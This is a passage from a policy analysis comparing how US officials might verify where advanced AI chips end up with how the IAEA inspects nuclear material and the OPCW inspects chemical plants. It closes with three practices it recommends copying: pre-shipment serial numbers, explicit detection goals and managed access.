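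Two visits a year would be too slow to meet any of these deadlines. Officers could meet the 58-day deadline by visiting every eight weeks, but only automatic signals from the chips could meet the six-day one. BIS also can't use one deadline for every site, as the IAEA can for a given material, because a larger theft of chips does its damage sooner. Late detection would still have some value, because the chips stay useful for years and BIS could stop the next shipment.

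### Access beyond the declared buildings

Inspectors can account carefully for declared material and still miss a weapons program, as they did in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center, but their routine inspections concentrated on the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium in other buildings, some of them at the same center.

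In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which supplements its inspection agreements and is now in force in more than 140 countries. A country that accepts it must also declare related activities, such as mining uranium and making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit other buildings at a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces and send the cloths to a laboratory. In 2003, samples from Iran's Natanz plant contained particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran's declarations had not explained.

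Unlike nuclear material, chips leave no dust for inspectors to detect. A secret data center does need electricity, cooling and a good network connection, so an unexplained 30-megawatt supply might lead officials to a large one, but not to a few racks in an ordinary office building. Governments do have an advantage that the IAEA lacked in 1991, because very few companies make advanced AI chips, and they could give BIS the serial number of every chip they sell. BIS would then know that a chip was missing from the declared sites, even if it didn't know where the chip was.

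The International Atomic Energy Agency must protect industrial secrets, and a country can reject an individual inspector. The Additional Protocol lets a country restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial information, as long as the inspectors can still verify what they came to check.

If the agency's governing board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match the country's account of how it was made. The board demanded access to two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the board reported the country to the Council. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job well, but neither they nor the Council could make North Korea comply.

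### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the case of AI chips because its inspectors visit ordinary private companies. Some of the chemicals it covers have both civilian and military uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is an ingredient of some inks and can be turned into mustard gas. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by danger and civilian use, and covers many other plants that could switch to making weapons. Countries declare the plants every year.

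Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) planned 241 industry inspections a year. About 170 were at plants that made none of the listed chemicals. More than 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so each would be inspected about once every 25 years on average. The OPCW chooses which of these plants to inspect partly at random, gives more weight to those that look easier to convert, and limits the number of visits to any one country.

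At a plant of this type, the company gets five days' notice and the inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors tour the site, read records, talk to staff and can ask for samples. They check whether the plant matches its declaration and whether it makes any of the most dangerous chemicals, which doesn't require the recipes for its products.

The treaty's term for protecting such secrets is "managed access". Its annex on verification describes the techniques for challenge inspections, which one member can demand if it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The host may remove papers from a desk, cover equipment, switch off screens, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

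Chemical analysis can follow the same principle. The OPCW's instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, where the software compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports only the matches. A company can therefore keep the ingredients of a pesticide secret while showing that it is not making nerve gas.

An officer at a data center could also use a blinded tool. BIS and the operator could agree on a program that reads all the billing records but displays only accounts with more than 758 chips or with payments from listed countries. However, the operator supplies those records and could have altered them, whereas a chemical inspector takes a sample from the pipe.

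Enforcement is weak here as well. No country has requested a challenge inspection, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation and would embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons.

### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for the most powerful AI systems. Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI development could become manageable if governments prepared early and developed ways to check hardware without exposing secrets.

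Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis took the opposite view in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for Chatham House, a London research institute. They stressed that nuclear safeguards deal with particular materials and facilities, while AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard even to define. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued more generally in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to see so much to detect cheating that inspections expose too many other secrets.

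That description fits AI chips poorly when inspectors check where the chips are, but very well when they check what the chips compute. An officer can confirm a serial number without learning anything about a customer's model, but may need to see the customer's data to confirm that it is running a recommender system. The critics are therefore right about controls on use, but their argument is much weaker against a system that only counts chips.

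Inspectors can monitor declared plutonium more easily than chips, because a country that wants to misuse it normally has to move or process it, which a camera or seal can reveal. A cloud company can change customers without touching a machine. Chemical plants are a better comparison, since a company can use the same equipment to make a pesticide or a weapon. But converting a chemical plant may take weeks and leave residues, while a cloud company can give a new customer access to 2,000 chips in an afternoon.

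The IAEA already covers more than four times as many sites as the 300 data centers assumed earlier for BIS, so the number of sites is a smaller problem than it appears. However, a data center needs more frequent checks than a reactor because a truck can carry away several racks overnight.

License conditions are easier to adopt and enforce than a treaty. BIS can refuse the next shipment the day after a failed visit without asking the Security Council, and it doesn't need 190 governments to agree on a text. But its authority lasts only while buyers want American chips, and it would have no right to inspect a data center full of Huawei chips. A treaty would cover data centers with either country's chips. However, negotiators would need years to write one, and China would have to accept inspections at home, so license conditions are more realistic for now.

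Treaties also handle reciprocity better. In the 1960s, allies such as West Germany worried that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage because countries with nuclear weapons would be exempt. In December 1967, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Inspecting them would do little to help detect bombs, since the United States was already known to have thousands, but the offer addressed the complaint about unfair competition. Malaysia could make the same complaint about data centers today, and the US government could address it by requiring the same counts of American cloud companies' chips.

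BIS staff already escort OPCW teams around American chemical plants, so the agency knows how managed access works from the host's side. However, a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis.

| | US arms exports | Nuclear material | Chemical industry | AI chips under a US license |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of authority | License or sales agreement | Treaty and agreement with the IAEA | Treaty | License condition |
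| What is declared | Buyer, use and, for sensitive items, serial numbers | Facility designs, stocks and every change | Plants, chemicals and approximate amounts | Buyer, use and whatever else BIS asks |
| Choice of sites | Watch list and risk; yearly checks for sensitive items | All declared facilities, some at short notice | Risk and weighted random selection | Mostly suspicion |
| Inspectors' powers | Count items and review storage | Measure, seal and film; take swabs | Tour, read records and take samples | Whatever the buyer and host government accept |
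| Protection of secrets | Confidential results | Confidentiality rules and limited access | Managed access and blinded analysis | Confidentiality law; terms of the license |
| After a breach | Denied licenses or suspended sales | Report to the Security Council | Loss of rights or report to the United Nations | Revoked license or Entity List |
| Reciprocity | None | Partial | Equal duties | None |

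### Three practices to copy

The first is Golden Sentry's rule that the government must receive serial numbers before the goods leave. Nvidia and the server makers already know the numbers, so they could file them with BIS cheaply.

BIS should also state, as the IAEA does, how large a loss it wants to detect, how soon and with what probability. It might publish a goal such as a 90% chance of detecting 758 missing chips within five months. BIS could then work out how many officers it needs, and Congress could see whether BIS's budget was large enough to meet the goal.

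The third is managed access, especially the duty to offer inspectors another way to answer their question. A data center operator could cover a tenant's racks or close a room, but it would have to propose a substitute, such as a test that shows only whether the expected chips respond. If no substitute satisfied the officer, BIS would record the visit as incomplete and hold the next shipment.
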